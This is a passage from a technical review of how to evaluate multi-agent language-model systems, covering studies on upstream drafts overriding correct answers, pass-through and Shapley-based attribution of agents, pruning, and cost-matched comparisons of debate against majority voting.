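A developer could instead check whether the sender's numbers appear in the receiver's answer, which would suggest that the receiver used the message but wouldn't show whether the message helped. Yang and colleagues found that Gemma reused distinctive numbers from wrong proposals to the same extent whether those proposals were helpful or harmful.

### Correct answers overridden

An integrator may have good reason to rely on proposals when a problem is hard. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong and colleagues tested receivers that had enough evidence to answer on their own. A sender drafted an answer, and the receiver got the draft with either the relevant passages or the full structure of the database. The study covered 750 tasks from five benchmarks and five receiving models, for 25 combinations of benchmark and model.

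In 2,667 cases, the receivers were right in at least two of three runs without the draft. With it, they got 297 of these wrong (11.1%). The highest rate was 32%, for Kimi K2.6 writing database queries. The researchers audited 82 changes from right to wrong, including some by a sixth receiver, GPT-5.4. In 77 of them (94%, interval 87% to 98%), the receiver gave the sender's wrong answer. If the drafts had merely confused the receivers, the errors would have been more varied.

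Control experiments make other explanations unlikely. They used 64 questions from HotpotQA, which requires facts from several passages, that the receiver, GPT-4o-mini, could answer alone but the sender got wrong. The receiver gave up its correct answer 17 times when the prompt attributed the draft to a teammate, 16 times when it named an "unverified tool" as the source, and 18 times when it named no source. The receiver still made 16 errors when explicitly told that the evidence takes precedence, compared with one when it saw no draft. Having it answer before seeing the draft didn't prevent the damage either. In the main example, giving the reviewer the filing should limit the harm from a bad draft, as Yu and colleagues' results also suggest, but telling the reviewer to trust the filing may not be enough.

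Despite these errors, the drafts had almost no effect on average (−0.6 points, with an interval from −4.1 to +3.3). They corrected some wrong answers and spoiled some right ones, and the balance differed between tasks. On HotpotQA, 21 of GPT-4o-mini's 159 correct answers became wrong and 8 of its 41 wrong answers became correct. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a similar benchmark, 1 of 67 correct answers became wrong and 29 of 53 wrong answers became correct. The sender was wrong half the time on HotpotQA and 13% of the time on 2WikiMultihopQA.

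The draft's value also depended on what else the receiver could read. On HotpotQA, the draft raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 34.3 points when the model had no evidence and lowered it by 5.7 points when the model had evidence.

One of the larger benefits may be partly an artefact of how the researchers hid the draft. They left its field in the prompt and filled it with "N/A", the kind of unusual input that Lowe and colleagues warn about. On DROP, a reading test, GPT-4o-mini scored 63.6% with the passage and "N/A", and 86.8% with the passage and a real draft. Yet the same model, acting as the sender, had scored 81.7%. The "N/A" probably made the receiver look less capable than it was, and the draft more useful.

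### Reversing the conclusion

Gong and colleagues also had another model rewrite each draft to support the opposite conclusion, so that wrong drafts became right and vice versa. The receiver's evidence stayed the same. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks.

| Benchmark and original draft | No draft | Original draft | Reversed draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, wrong (100 questions) | 57.4% | 37.0% | 66.7% |
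| HotpotQA, right (100) | 90.8% | 96.0% | 57.0% |
| LBMusique, wrong (70) | 11.0% | 8.0% | 50.2% |
| LBMusique, right (90) | 68.2% | 90.3% | 50.9% |

Accuracy rose and fell with the quality of the draft in all 11 combinations of receiver and benchmark tested. On HotpotQA, corrupting a correct draft lowered accuracy by 39 points, even though the receiver still had the evidence for the right answer.

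The rewriting changed the reasoning as well as the conclusion, so a further test made a much smaller edit to correct drafts, changing only the final answer and at most one sentence that stated it. On LBMusique, this overturned 12 of 48 correct answers from GPT-4o-mini and 13 of 51 from DeepSeek-V3.2. On HotpotQA, it overturned 9 of 81 and 10 of 80 for the same two models. Kimi K2.6 changed only 5 of 132 answers across the two benchmarks, and on database queries three receivers together changed 1 of 113. Wrong drafts often misled receivers on database queries, so the reasoning in those drafts probably mattered more than the final answer.

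An experimenter can also vary a message by degrees instead of reversing it. In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) showed an agent five responses from other agents and varied how strongly these endorsed a value, such as obedience. They then fitted a straight line relating the agent's own endorsement, scored from 0 to 10, to the other agents' average score. The average slope ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 to 0.61 for Gemma 3, where a one-point rise in the others' average raised the agent's own score by 0.61 points on average. The study measured expressed values, not accuracy, but the method would suit measuring how far a writer's tone follows the analyst's.

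### What it costs to remove messages

Since wrong drafts do harm, a developer might want to remove them. On database queries, removing wrong drafts raised accuracy by 10.9 points, while removing right ones lowered it by 20.7. If a share q of the removed drafts is wrong, removal helps only when

10.9 × q > 20.7 × (1 − q),

which means that q has to exceed 66%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, removing wrong drafts gained only 1.7 points and removing right ones cost 25.4, so q has to exceed 94%.

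Gong and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to flag drafts that were probably wrong. On database queries, 92% of the flagged drafts were wrong, and removing them raised accuracy from 40.0% to 46.0%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, only 35% of the flagged drafts were wrong, and removing them lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 73.0%. Both changes are in the direction the calculation predicts, though the second is small enough to be chance. The same detector can therefore help in one pipeline and hurt in another, depending mainly on how often the sender is wrong.

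All of these tasks have short answers that a program can score, and the evidence was always complete. A receiver with incomplete evidence would have more reason to follow the draft, so the share of overridden answers could differ in practice.

### Missing, unsent or unused

A swap test can show that a message didn't help, but not why. Chu and Shen name three requirements for a useful message. Sufficiency means the format can carry what the reader needs, selection means the sender includes the right facts, and utilization means the reader draws the right conclusion from them.

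To find out which requirement failed, they give the same model all the evidence directly. If it still gets the answer wrong, the problem lies at least partly in the reader. If it gets the answer right, they check whether the message contained the facts it needed.

The failure in the connector task described earlier, where the agents exchanged only probabilities, was one of sufficiency. The probabilities were exact, but messages in that format couldn't include the facts, so a better sender model wouldn't have helped.

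In another version of the task, the agents took turns choosing which facts to send. In 60 cases, the smaller Qwen model made 10 errors and the larger one 7. Each time a model made an error, the message lacked a needed fact, and the same model answered correctly when it had all the facts. These errors were largely due to the developers' limits rather than poor selection. The first agent had 21 tokens and a recommendation to send at most two facts, although its three relevant facts would have fitted into 19 tokens. When both agents had 32 tokens and a recommendation to send up to four facts, they answered all 60 cases correctly.

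Selection also failed when one agent had to ask another for an entry in a table. Google's small Gemma model omitted the question in 32 of 50 exchanges, usually by sending an empty message in a valid format. The final answer was correct in all 16 exchanges where both the question and the right entry arrived. With the smaller Qwen model, all 18 errors occurred when the question was missing. In 17 of them, the reader still rated its answer as certain, so its stated confidence could not be used to detect that anything was missing.

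In the failure of utilization described earlier, the reader received a complete table of 1,024 entries but needed more room to reason before it got every answer right. By contrast, a second look at the same messages changed only 4 of 900 forecasts by the smaller Qwen model and none by the larger, so the review step was a relay.

Each diagnosis points to a different repair. A developer can change the format, give the sender more room or tell it what the reader will need, or give the reader more time to reason. Gong and colleagues' overridden answers are also failures on the reader's side, but asking the models to think step by step helped on some tasks and made results worse on others.

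### How to test one handoff

Suppose a developer wants to test the handoff from the analyst to the writer, and the writer can also see the researcher's figures. The test could run as follows:

1. Collect about 100 past cases and list the facts that each report has to get right. Save the figures and the analyst's message for each case, so that the analyst doesn't have to run again.
2. Run the writer with the figures alone, leaving out the field for the analysis and any instruction that mentions it.
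3. Run it with neutral text of the same length, with another company's analysis, and with an analysis that the writer has produced from the figures at the same cost as the analyst's.
4. Run it twice with the real message. The disagreement between these runs shows how much of any difference could be chance.
5. Compare the settings case by case, and count the reports that improved separately from those that got worse.
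6. Where the report is wrong, check whether the missing fact was in the message.

Neutral text is a better baseline for measuring the value of the content than another company's analysis, which mainly shows how far the writer will follow a bad message. If that analysis keeps the original company's name, the writer may notice the mistake and ignore the text. If the developer changes the name, the analysis becomes a set of planted errors.

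If the analyst's message is the writer's only input, running the writer without it would be pointless. The developer should instead replace the message with the researcher's figures, as in the pass-through test.

The procedure takes seven runs per case, six for reports and one for an extra analysis, or 700 runs for 100 cases. A complete report in Koshkin and colleagues' system cost about a dollar, and each of these runs involves only one stage, so together they should cost less than $700.

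A test on 100 cases can detect only large effects. Suppose the real message turns 13 wrong reports into right ones and 7 right reports into wrong ones. The gain is 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to +15. Narrowing the interval to ±4 points would take about 470 cases and 3,300 runs, and preparing the correct answers for 470 reports would probably cost more than the runs. A developer who can't afford the full procedure should start by comparing the analyst's message with the writer's own analysis, because that comparison bears most directly on whether to keep the analyst.

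## Removed and replaced agents: how much each one matters

Researchers measure what an agent adds to the whole system by removing or replacing it and comparing the final results, whereas changing a message tests a single handoff. The measured contribution depends on the replacement and on which other agents remain, so the same agent can score zero on one measure and high on another.

### Three scores for an agent

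Let N be the full team of n agents, and let v(S) be the system's average result when only the agents in group S take part, for example the share of reports with correct figures. The leave-one-out score of agent i is the loss from removing i alone:

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i).

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, also takes smaller teams into account. Suppose the agents join one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of i is the average change in the result when i joins:

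φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every group S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the agents in S have joined before i. Unlike leave-one-out scores, which generally don't have this property, the Shapley values of all the agents add up to the difference between the full team's result and the result with no agents.

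The pass-through test described earlier compares the full team with one in which i only forwards its input:

PT(i) = v(N) − v(N with i forwarding its input).

On all three measures, a positive score means the agent improved the result and a negative score means it made the result worse.

### Three agents with the same answer

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives an example in which three agents each produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Any team with at least one agent scores 14. Removing one agent leaves the score at 14, so each agent's leave-one-out score is 14 − 14 = 0. If the agents join in a random order, each has a one-in-three chance of joining first and adding 14 points, and otherwise adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 14/3, or about 4.67.

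The zero means that a developer can remove any one agent without loss, but not all three, because once two are removed, the last has a leave-one-out score of 14. The 4.67 is a reasonable basis for dividing a fee if three companies supplied the agents, but not for predicting the effect of removing one.

Each agent's Shapley value is the same in this team as in the opposite kind of team, which scores 14 if all three agents take part and zero otherwise. There, each agent adds 14 points when it joins last, which again happens in a third of the orders.

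| | Any one agent is enough | All three are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0 | 14 |
| Shapley value of each | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Team's score after losing one agent | 14 | 0 |

Jiang and colleagues also report a medical question on which agents A, B and C had Shapley values of 3, 11 and 0 and leave-one-out scores of 0, 8 and 0. If C adds nothing to any group, then A alone would score 6, B alone 14, and the two together 14. The paper treats the difference between the two sets of scores as an error in leave-one-out. That is fair if the aim is to share credit, but a developer deciding whether to remove A should use its leave-one-out score of 0, because B scores 14 with or without A.

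A different formula would not remove the conflict. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves that once agents interact, no single number per agent can add up to the right value for every group. In the medical case, A scores 6 alone and B scores 14 alone, so those would have to be their numbers, but they add up to 20 and the pair scores only 14. A full account has to give A's contribution for each possible set of other agents, which here means 6 points without B and none with B. An agent in a team of n has 2ⁿ⁻¹ such contributions.

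An agent's score can therefore change a great deal while the agent stays the same. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026), four Qwen models of different sizes propose plans and rate one another's proposals, and one model then carries out its plan. On the hardest coding tasks, the largest model accounted for 65.8% of the total Shapley value. Its share fell to 30.4% once the cheaper models could learn from a memory of past proposals.

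Without that memory, the largest model had the highest Shapley value on every group of tasks, even though it did not always carry out the most plans. Part of this score probably came from its ratings of other models' plans, so counting how often a system uses an agent's own work can understate that agent's contribution. The count can also overstate it. If two agents give the same correct answer and the system publishes the first agent's version 80% of the time, the system would still have the correct answer without the first agent.

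### Four interventions compared

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, tested how far such scores depend on what the experimenter does to the agent. They used four benchmarks: PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft), WorkBench (office tasks with calendars, email and customer records), BrowseComp-Plus (research questions on a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents) and LiveCodeBench (competitive programming). Teams of four or five agents, all running on GPT-5.4, worked in four arrangements:

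- independent agents that exchange no messages
- peers that share their findings with everyone
- workers under an additional agent, an orchestrator
- workers under an orchestrator who also message one another.

The study tested each agent by removing it, asking a judge model to predict the result without it, replacing its model with the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, or giving it a prompt written by an automatic optimiser. To calculate Shapley values, the study ran the possible subsets of each team on 100 tasks. The table covers the interventions actually carried out, with one case for each agent in each arrangement and benchmark.

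| Intervention | Direction of effect on success | Median size of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Fell in 91% of cases | 2.6 points |
| Model replacement | Rose in 46% of cases | 1.2 points |
| Prompt optimisation | Rose in 61% of cases | not reported |

The 91% comes from Shapley values, which include small teams where almost any extra agent helps, so it doesn't mean that 91% of the agents were necessary. The independent arrangement also returns the first successful attempt, so another agent can hardly do harm.

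The results were different for full teams, which are what a developer starts with. The researchers used leave-one-out scores to pick the agent that looked most removable, removed it, and tested the smaller team on 200 new tasks. Success held steady or rose in 12 of the 16 combinations of benchmark and arrangement, with up to 33% fewer tokens. On WorkBench, success rose by 3.5 points on average while token use fell by 26.5%. On BrowseComp-Plus, success fell by 1 to 4 points in the three arrangements where agents communicate.

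An improvement in 12 of 16 combinations is modest evidence, since about half would improve by chance if removal made no difference. But Lu and colleagues got a similar result with teams that ran on three other models. Removing the top-ranked agent improved success in 83% of settings, by 6.4 points on average. Removing further agents eventually lowered success.

WorkBench also contained a real redundant pair, two agents that both handled customer records and email. The second added nothing when the first was present. Most agents on this benchmark had leave-one-out scores near zero, and in the peer arrangement the leave-one-out ranking had a correlation of only 0.10 with the Shapley ranking. The average correlation between the two rankings across all benchmarks and arrangements was 0.82.

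The nearly even split for model replacement suggests that most of these agents didn't need GPT-5.4 specifically. It doesn't show that the team could work without them, because another model was still doing their job. The result also depends on the substitute. In another PlanCraft test, agents running on the small Llama-3.2-3B took almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent had about the same effect as removing it. A weaker model also doesn't always save money, since replacing one to three agents on WorkBench with GPT-OSS-120B raised the team's token use by 19% to 73%.

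Removal scores were also a poor guide to which agent to improve. On LiveCodeBench, removing the agent that writes the code severely reduced performance, but optimising its prompt gained only 2 or 3 points. Averaged over the benchmarks, optimising the prompt of the agent with the highest removal score brought success to 44.2%, compared with 48.0% when the agent was chosen by its measured response to a new prompt. Testing the intended change is therefore a better guide than removing the agent.

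The ranking of agents can also depend on how success is measured. Lu and colleagues tested MDTeamGPT, a team of agents for medical consultations, by replacing the GPT-5-mini model behind each agent with a Qwen model. Replacing it in the specialist agents slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the medical ethics score by 6 points. Replacing it in the specialists, the triage agent and the reviewer of reasoning together raised the ethics score by 4 points, while accuracy held steady. Removing three agents instead lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. The tests used 100 diagnostic and 200 ethics questions, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

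### Estimates without a new run

Having a judge model predict the result of removing an agent costs little, because nobody has to run the smaller team. Testing every agent once on PlanCraft cost $213 with real removals and $3 with a judge. But the judges were wrong in 30% to 52% of PlanCraft cases, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. In most of their errors, they predicted success for teams that failed.

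A stronger judge did not help. GPT-5.4 overestimated success more than GPT-5-mini did, and its ranking of teams correlated with the real results at between −0.06 and 0.67, depending on the arrangement. Repeating the real removals gave correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 between runs. Judges did better when the effect of a removal was obvious. With independent agents on LiveCodeBench, they correctly predicted that a team without the coding agent would almost always fail.

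Jiang and colleagues propose working out each agent's contribution from the transcript of a single run. A model traces each scored point in the final answer back through the messages to the agents whose content supports it, and a formula divides the credit. In their example, agent B finds a key piece of evidence, C rewrites it, and E bases the answer on B's version. B and E each get half the credit, and C gets none.

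This method detects the relay only because E had read B's version. If E had seen only C's rewrite, every path from the evidence to the answer would run through C. The formula would then give each agent a third of the credit, even though C had done the same work. In a strict pipeline, a relay would therefore get as much credit as every other agent.

On 50 medical questions, the method's estimates differed from the Shapley values by an average of 6.6 points, compared with 15.1 for leave-one-out, and it used a seventh of the calls that an exact calculation needs. The agents worked separately and a program combined their answers, so the test is weak evidence about pipelines.

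### When removal stops the system

In every team with an orchestrator that Lu and colleagues tested, removing the orchestrator hurt performance more than removing any other agent. The orchestrator's Shapley value was between 16 and 34 points, but replacing its model changed success by only −4 to +3 points.

The gap probably exists because the orchestrator assigns the workers' subtasks and writes the final answer, so the system can't divide or finish the task without one. Researchers commonly score a team that can't run as zero, which gives the orchestrator credit for everything the workers would have achieved. An orchestrator that hands out pointless subtasks, like the one in Kim and colleagues' Minecraft example, could therefore get a high score.

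The coding agent on LiveCodeBench is a similar case. It had a Shapley value of 62 points among independent agents and 64 among peers, but only this agent was allowed to write a solution, so the score reflects both its skill and the developers' decision to give one agent that tool.

Parts of a single agent can also have this problem. *SHarP* (2026), which removes instructions and tools from agents to save tokens, describes an agent that lost the tool for submitting its answer. It could still write the answer but couldn't finish normally, so its costs rose. By contrast, removing an instruction to look for cheaper products saved a shopping agent 52 queries without changing the five products it chose or the price.

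Strict pipelines are the extreme case, because deleting any stage breaks them. Suppose the pipeline in the main example gets 80 of 100 reports right and produces nothing if a stage is missing, and that replacing each stage with simple forwarding gives the results in the last column.

| Stage | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Pass-through | Correct reports with forwarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 80 | 20 | 75 | 5 |
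| Analyst | 80 | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| Writer | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Reviewer | 80 | 20 | 6 | 74 |

Leave-one-out and Shapley give all four stages the same score, whatever the stages do, because the software needs all four to run. The pass-through test keeps the software running, so it can show that the writer adds nothing to the accuracy of the figures.

Ben-Gal and Tong avoid the breakdown with another method, called retention, which keeps the agent in its position and compares the result of its actual output with the average result over the outputs it might have produced. This is useful for training because it rewards an agent for doing better than usual. But an excellent agent that always produces the same output would score zero, just as a consistent relay would, so a developer can't use retention to decide which stages to keep.

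*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of the Shapley value that replaces each absent agent with a fixed substitute. The substitute can be silent, run on an older model or send a masked message. If it forwarded its input instead, the formula would average the pass-through test over every possible group of working stages. It would then credit both members of a redundant pair, but would not credit a stage merely for keeping the software running. The paper reports no experiments.

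### Where the pass-through test can mislead

For some agents, we have to define what it means to forward the input. A reviewer forwards its input by approving every draft. For an orchestrator, the nearest equivalent is to give each worker the whole task and combine the answers by a fixed rule. Lu and colleagues' software already uses a generic plan when it can't read the orchestrator's plan. Comparing results under the two plans would show what the orchestrator's planning adds.

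An input that the next stage doesn't expect can also distort the result, as the "N/A" in Gong and colleagues' experiment probably did. If the writer's prompt asks for "the analyst's conclusions", the developer should change it to describe the raw figures that the writer now receives.

A score of zero can also be misleading. If two reviewers catch the same mistakes, each scores zero because removing one leaves the other to catch them. Replacing both at once would reveal the overlap. A reviewer can also look like a relay if the test contains few mistakes. If 1% of drafts are bad, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no bad drafts, and even a perfect reviewer would then score zero. Drafts with planted errors are a better test for such a stage.

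A stage that doesn't change the result may still save money. If the writer reaches the same conclusions without the analyst but uses twice as many tokens, the analyst is only a relay but may be worth its cost. The developer can check this by recording the whole pipeline's token use with and without the analyst.

### Pruning agents and links

Some methods use importance scores to shrink a team automatically. DyLAN (2023) has agents rate one another and passes the ratings through the network to score each agent. AgentDropout (2025) starts with a densely connected team, scores the agents and the links between them, and drops those with low scores in each round.

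Later studies found that moderate pruning often does little harm. In *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), removing 20% of agents along with some links cut token use by 25% and raised average accuracy from 89.6% to 90.7%. Removing 40% of agents cut token use by 43% but lowered accuracy to 88.7%, largely because the score on a programming test fell by 6.5 points. The study used these same results to choose how much to prune, so the gain from removing 20% is probably somewhat overstated.

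A small loss of accuracy after pruning doesn't show that the method removed the right things. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared several methods with random pruning of the same amount. Over 20 settings, the methods lowered accuracy by 0.77 points on average, and random pruning lowered it by 0.44. This small difference gives no reason to think that the importance scores helped. In one test with school arithmetic problems, the AgentPrune method raised token use because it added a final agent that had to read the output of all the others.

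So, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, used AgentDropout to prune teams of agents for one kind of question and then gave them another. A team pruned for legal questions scored 41.8% on science questions, slightly better than the 38.9% scored by a team pruned for science. In the transcripts, however, they found agents that ignored their roles or the other agents. An agent meant to extract legal text attempted physics calculations, and a "validator" ignored the answer it was supposed to check and solved the problem again.

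Two measures showed this breakdown. Role alignment is high when an agent's output resembles its role description and differs from the other agents' outputs. The legal team's role alignment on science questions fell to 22% of its value on legal questions. Connection significance combines how closely an agent's output resembles the messages it received with a judge model's verdict on whether those messages were useful. It became negative, meaning that influential messages were mostly unhelpful.

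Part of the fall in role alignment was inevitable. A sensible answer to a physics question doesn't resemble a legal expert's job description, so an agent that abandons an unsuitable role scores badly even if it is right to do so. But the main conclusion, that a good final score doesn't show that the agents are cooperating, doesn't depend on this measure. So and colleagues also swapped parts between teams. Giving a team the links from a team prepared for another subject lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average, while giving it the other team's roles lowered accuracy by 13 points.

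The links mattered most on questions that require facts from several documents, where using the wrong links lowered scores by 5.4 points. They made little difference on other questions, which fits the finding that random pruning works about as well as careful pruning. The models were probably answering most questions by themselves.

A pruned team can also fail almost completely on a new kind of task. One that So and colleagues had prepared for true-or-false questions scored 0.6% on multiple-choice legal questions, so a developer should test a pruned team again whenever the task changes.

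### The cost of testing every agent

For a system of n agents, leave-one-out needs n + 1 versions of the system and the exact Shapley value needs 2ⁿ − 1. With four agents, that is 5 versions compared with 15, and with ten agents, 11 compared with 1,023. Lu and colleagues reported these costs for removal tests, for one run on each benchmark in all four arrangements:

| Benchmark | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
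|---|---|---|
| WorkBench | $44 | $145 |
| PlanCraft | $213 | $705 |
| LiveCodeBench | $625 | $1,354 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | $1,857 | $4,165 |

The gap in cost is smaller than the gap in the number of versions, partly because small teams use fewer tokens. Leave-one-out still cost about $2,700 for all four benchmarks, 43% as much as the Shapley values. The Shapley ranking cost more but was hardly better at choosing which agents to change.

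A pass-through test on a pipeline can cost much less, because the stages before the replaced one don't have to run again. For the reviewer in the main example, the result with forwarding is the writer's first draft, which is already in the log. Testing the writer requires rerunning only the reviewer, while testing the analyst requires rerunning two stages and testing the researcher three. If the stages cost about the same, testing all four takes one and a half extra pipeline runs per report. At a dollar per run, reports on 100 companies would cost about $100, and the tests would add about $150.

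The developer can then run the same test on each of the six pairs of stages, which would reveal any two stages that can each make up for the loss of the other. Before removing anything, the developer should repeat the comparison on new companies, as Lu and colleagues did with 200 separate tasks, because the stage that looks most removable in one sample may look that way partly by chance.

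## Comparisons at equal cost: do more agents add anything

Removing an agent can show whether a team needs it, but not whether the team was worth building, because the developer could have spent the same money on longer reasoning or repeated attempts by a single agent. Many published gains for multi-agent systems come from comparisons with a single quick answer, which uses far less computation than a team.

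### Debate against a vote

Five agents that exchange messages for three rounds make about 15 model calls. If they do better than a single call, the gain may come from the messages, the extra attempts or the extra reasoning. Extra attempts help even without messages, as in the earlier example where a vote over three independent readings raised accuracy from 90% to 97%.

Debate makes it possible to separate these effects because each agent answers alone before reading the others' answers and revising its own. A majority vote on those first answers gives the plain voting result, and the difference between that result and the debate's final one shows what the discussion added.

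*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks, using five agents that ran on either a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model or an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the average over both models.

| Method | Accuracy | Compared with a single run |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 0.670 | – |
| Debate, two rounds | 0.715 | +0.045 |
| Vote of five, no debate | 0.747 | +0.076 |

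Debate scored about 3 points lower than the vote, even though it used more calls. Its apparent gain of 4.5 points comes from comparing only the first two rows.

Nearly all of that loss came from two of the seven benchmarks, simple arithmetic and school mathematics, where debate scored 11 points below the vote on average. With Qwen, the vote got 99% of the arithmetic questions right and a single run got 81%, while debate got 76% after two rounds and 67% after five. On the other five benchmarks, the average difference between debate and the vote was close to zero.

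In the worst design, a central agent read all the answers and wrote a new one in each round. With Llama, this design scored 0.567 after five rounds, while a single run scored 0.620. It is the design most like a pipeline because everything passes through one stage.

Choi and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, debate does not make agents more accurate on average. In their model, an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball, and for every answer it reads, it adds a ball of the matching colour. Suppose six of its ten balls have the right colour, and it reads four answers from agents with identical urns. On average, 2.4 of the four new balls will have the right colour, so the expected share of right-coloured balls stays at 60%. The share may rise or fall in any single debate, but these changes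 average out to zero.

The proof assumes that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. Debate would help if agents could recognise a good argument, and the disagreement is about how often they can. In one test, the researchers kept each correct answer unchanged once an agent gave it, which raised Qwen's average after five rounds from 0.708 to 0.829. This method requires knowing the correct answers in advance. A practical version, in which agents keep any answer that matches the majority, reached about 0.763 after two rounds, slightly below the plain vote at 0.769.

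Results were similar for a larger Qwen model on school mathematics, with 94.3% for the vote and 94.0% for debate. Assigning the agents personas such as doctor and psychologist put debate ahead on medical questions, 84.2% to 82.4%, but the difference was about five questions.

All of these models are weak by current standards. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) argues that repeated attempts by a strong model are nearly identical and so add little. If so, the vote is easier to beat than it used to be, but a debate among nearly identical agents also has fewer differences to draw on.

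### When a gain counts

Under a rule proposed by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, an experimenter can credit a team of agents with a gain only if the team beats a baseline that used at least as much of a chosen resource. The experimenter can rule out a gain if a baseline does at least as well as the team while using no more of that resource. The resource can be thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of attempts or the number of tool calls. No experiment can equalise all of these, so the experimenter should choose the resource before seeing the results.

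The rule is designed to make it easier to reject a gain than to confirm one. In the debate study, the vote did at least as well as debate in 8 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, which rules out a gain from debate in those cases. Debate did better in the other 6, but it also used more computation, so those cases remain undecided.

For a debate among K agents over T rounds, counting the first answers as a round, the number of single answers that cost the same number of tokens is

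k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r,

where r is the share of the tokens in a single call that the model writes rather than reads. The first term counts the calls. The second adds the cost of reading the other agents' latest answers in every round after the first. With five agents, three rounds and r = 0.2, k is 23, so a vote of five would be far too cheap a baseline for crediting the debate with a gain.

Open-ended work such as a report has no short answer to vote on, so the paper recommends generating several independent drafts and having another call choose or combine them. In the main example, a developer could have one agent with all the tools write several reports and a final call select the best, at the same total cost as the pipeline.

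In an audit published in November 2026, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this accounting to 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies. For 318 comparisons, the studies reported both a single quick answer and a baseline with repeated attempts. The multi-agent system beat the quick answer in 123 of them, but in 53 of those 123 it did not beat the baseline with repeated attempts.

By the audit's main estimate, only 15 of the 53 gains that reversed were originally larger than chance could easily produce. The other 38 were doubtful before the baseline changed, so their reversals don't show that extra attempts had been mistaken for teamwork. Small test sets explain the reversals as much as weak comparisons do.

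Against repeated attempts or a matched budget, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average. I would not read that as an estimate for multi-agent systems in general, 

because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits and one paper supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. These systems scored 3.2 points below even a single quick answer, which suggests that many of them were simply poor. In the two studies that matched a resource explicitly, the deficit was only 1.2 points. The choice of baseline also depends on who is testing. A system by Ke and colleagues gained 8.9 points over the baselines in its own paper and lost 2.4 points in a later audit.

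### Equal thinking budgets

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (April 2026), Tran and Kiela limited thinking tokens, the text a model produces while reasoning, before it answers. They used Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The questions came from FRAMES and from the part of MuSiQue that requires four linked facts.

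A single agent could spend the whole budget in one call. In the sequential design, a planner split the question into steps, workers carried them out in order with equal shares of the budget, and a final agent wrote the answer. Four other designs included a debate between two agents. The table shows average accuracy over all models and both sets of questions.

| Thinking budget (tokens) | Single agent | Sequential pipeline | Debate |
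|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.370 |
| 500 | 0.390 | 0.376 | 0.380 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.388 |
| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.389 | 0.403 |
| 5,000 | 0.427 | 0.386 | 0.420 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.420 |

From 1,000 tokens upwards, debate almost catches up but the pipeline stays 3 to 4 points behind, so more thinking doesn't make up for whatever the pipeline loses.

The exception is the smallest budget, 100 tokens, where the pipeline leads by 7 points and debate by 8. That is too few tokens for any design to reason usefully before it answers. But the limit doesn't cover the answers themselves, so a team may be doing some of its reasoning in the messages between agents.

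Equal token budgets also didn't lead to equal amounts of visible reasoning. With a budget of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced roughly 220 to 290 tokens of visible reasoning as a single agent and 480 to 570 in the pipeline. The pipeline did worse despite reasoning more, which strengthens the evidence against it, but the same imbalance weakens the evidence from comparisons that a team won. On MuSiQue with 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% in a debate and 41.9% alone. A prompt that encouraged the single agent to analyse the question first raised its score to 45.5%, closing most of the gap.

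Tran and Kiela also compared the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash question by question. Out of 1,175 questions, only the single agent was right on 124 and only the pipeline on 72. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared somewhere in the pipeline's reasoning but was missing from its final answer. The single agent lost a correct answer in the same way in 9 of the 72. One would expect handoffs to cause this kind of failure, but it accounts for less than a fifth of the questions that only the single agent got right.

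### Where several agents do better

The theory predicts that a pipeline should do better relative to a single agent when the single agent can't use its context properly. Tran and Kiela tested this with Qwen3-30B by damaging the context. The pipeline did better than the single agent when they masked 70% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, but the single agent did better when they damaged only 30%. The single agent also did better when they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, which is closer to the clutter an agent would meet in practice. Anchan and Sen's ledger experiment, described earlier, is better evidence for a chain because its context was long rather than damaged.

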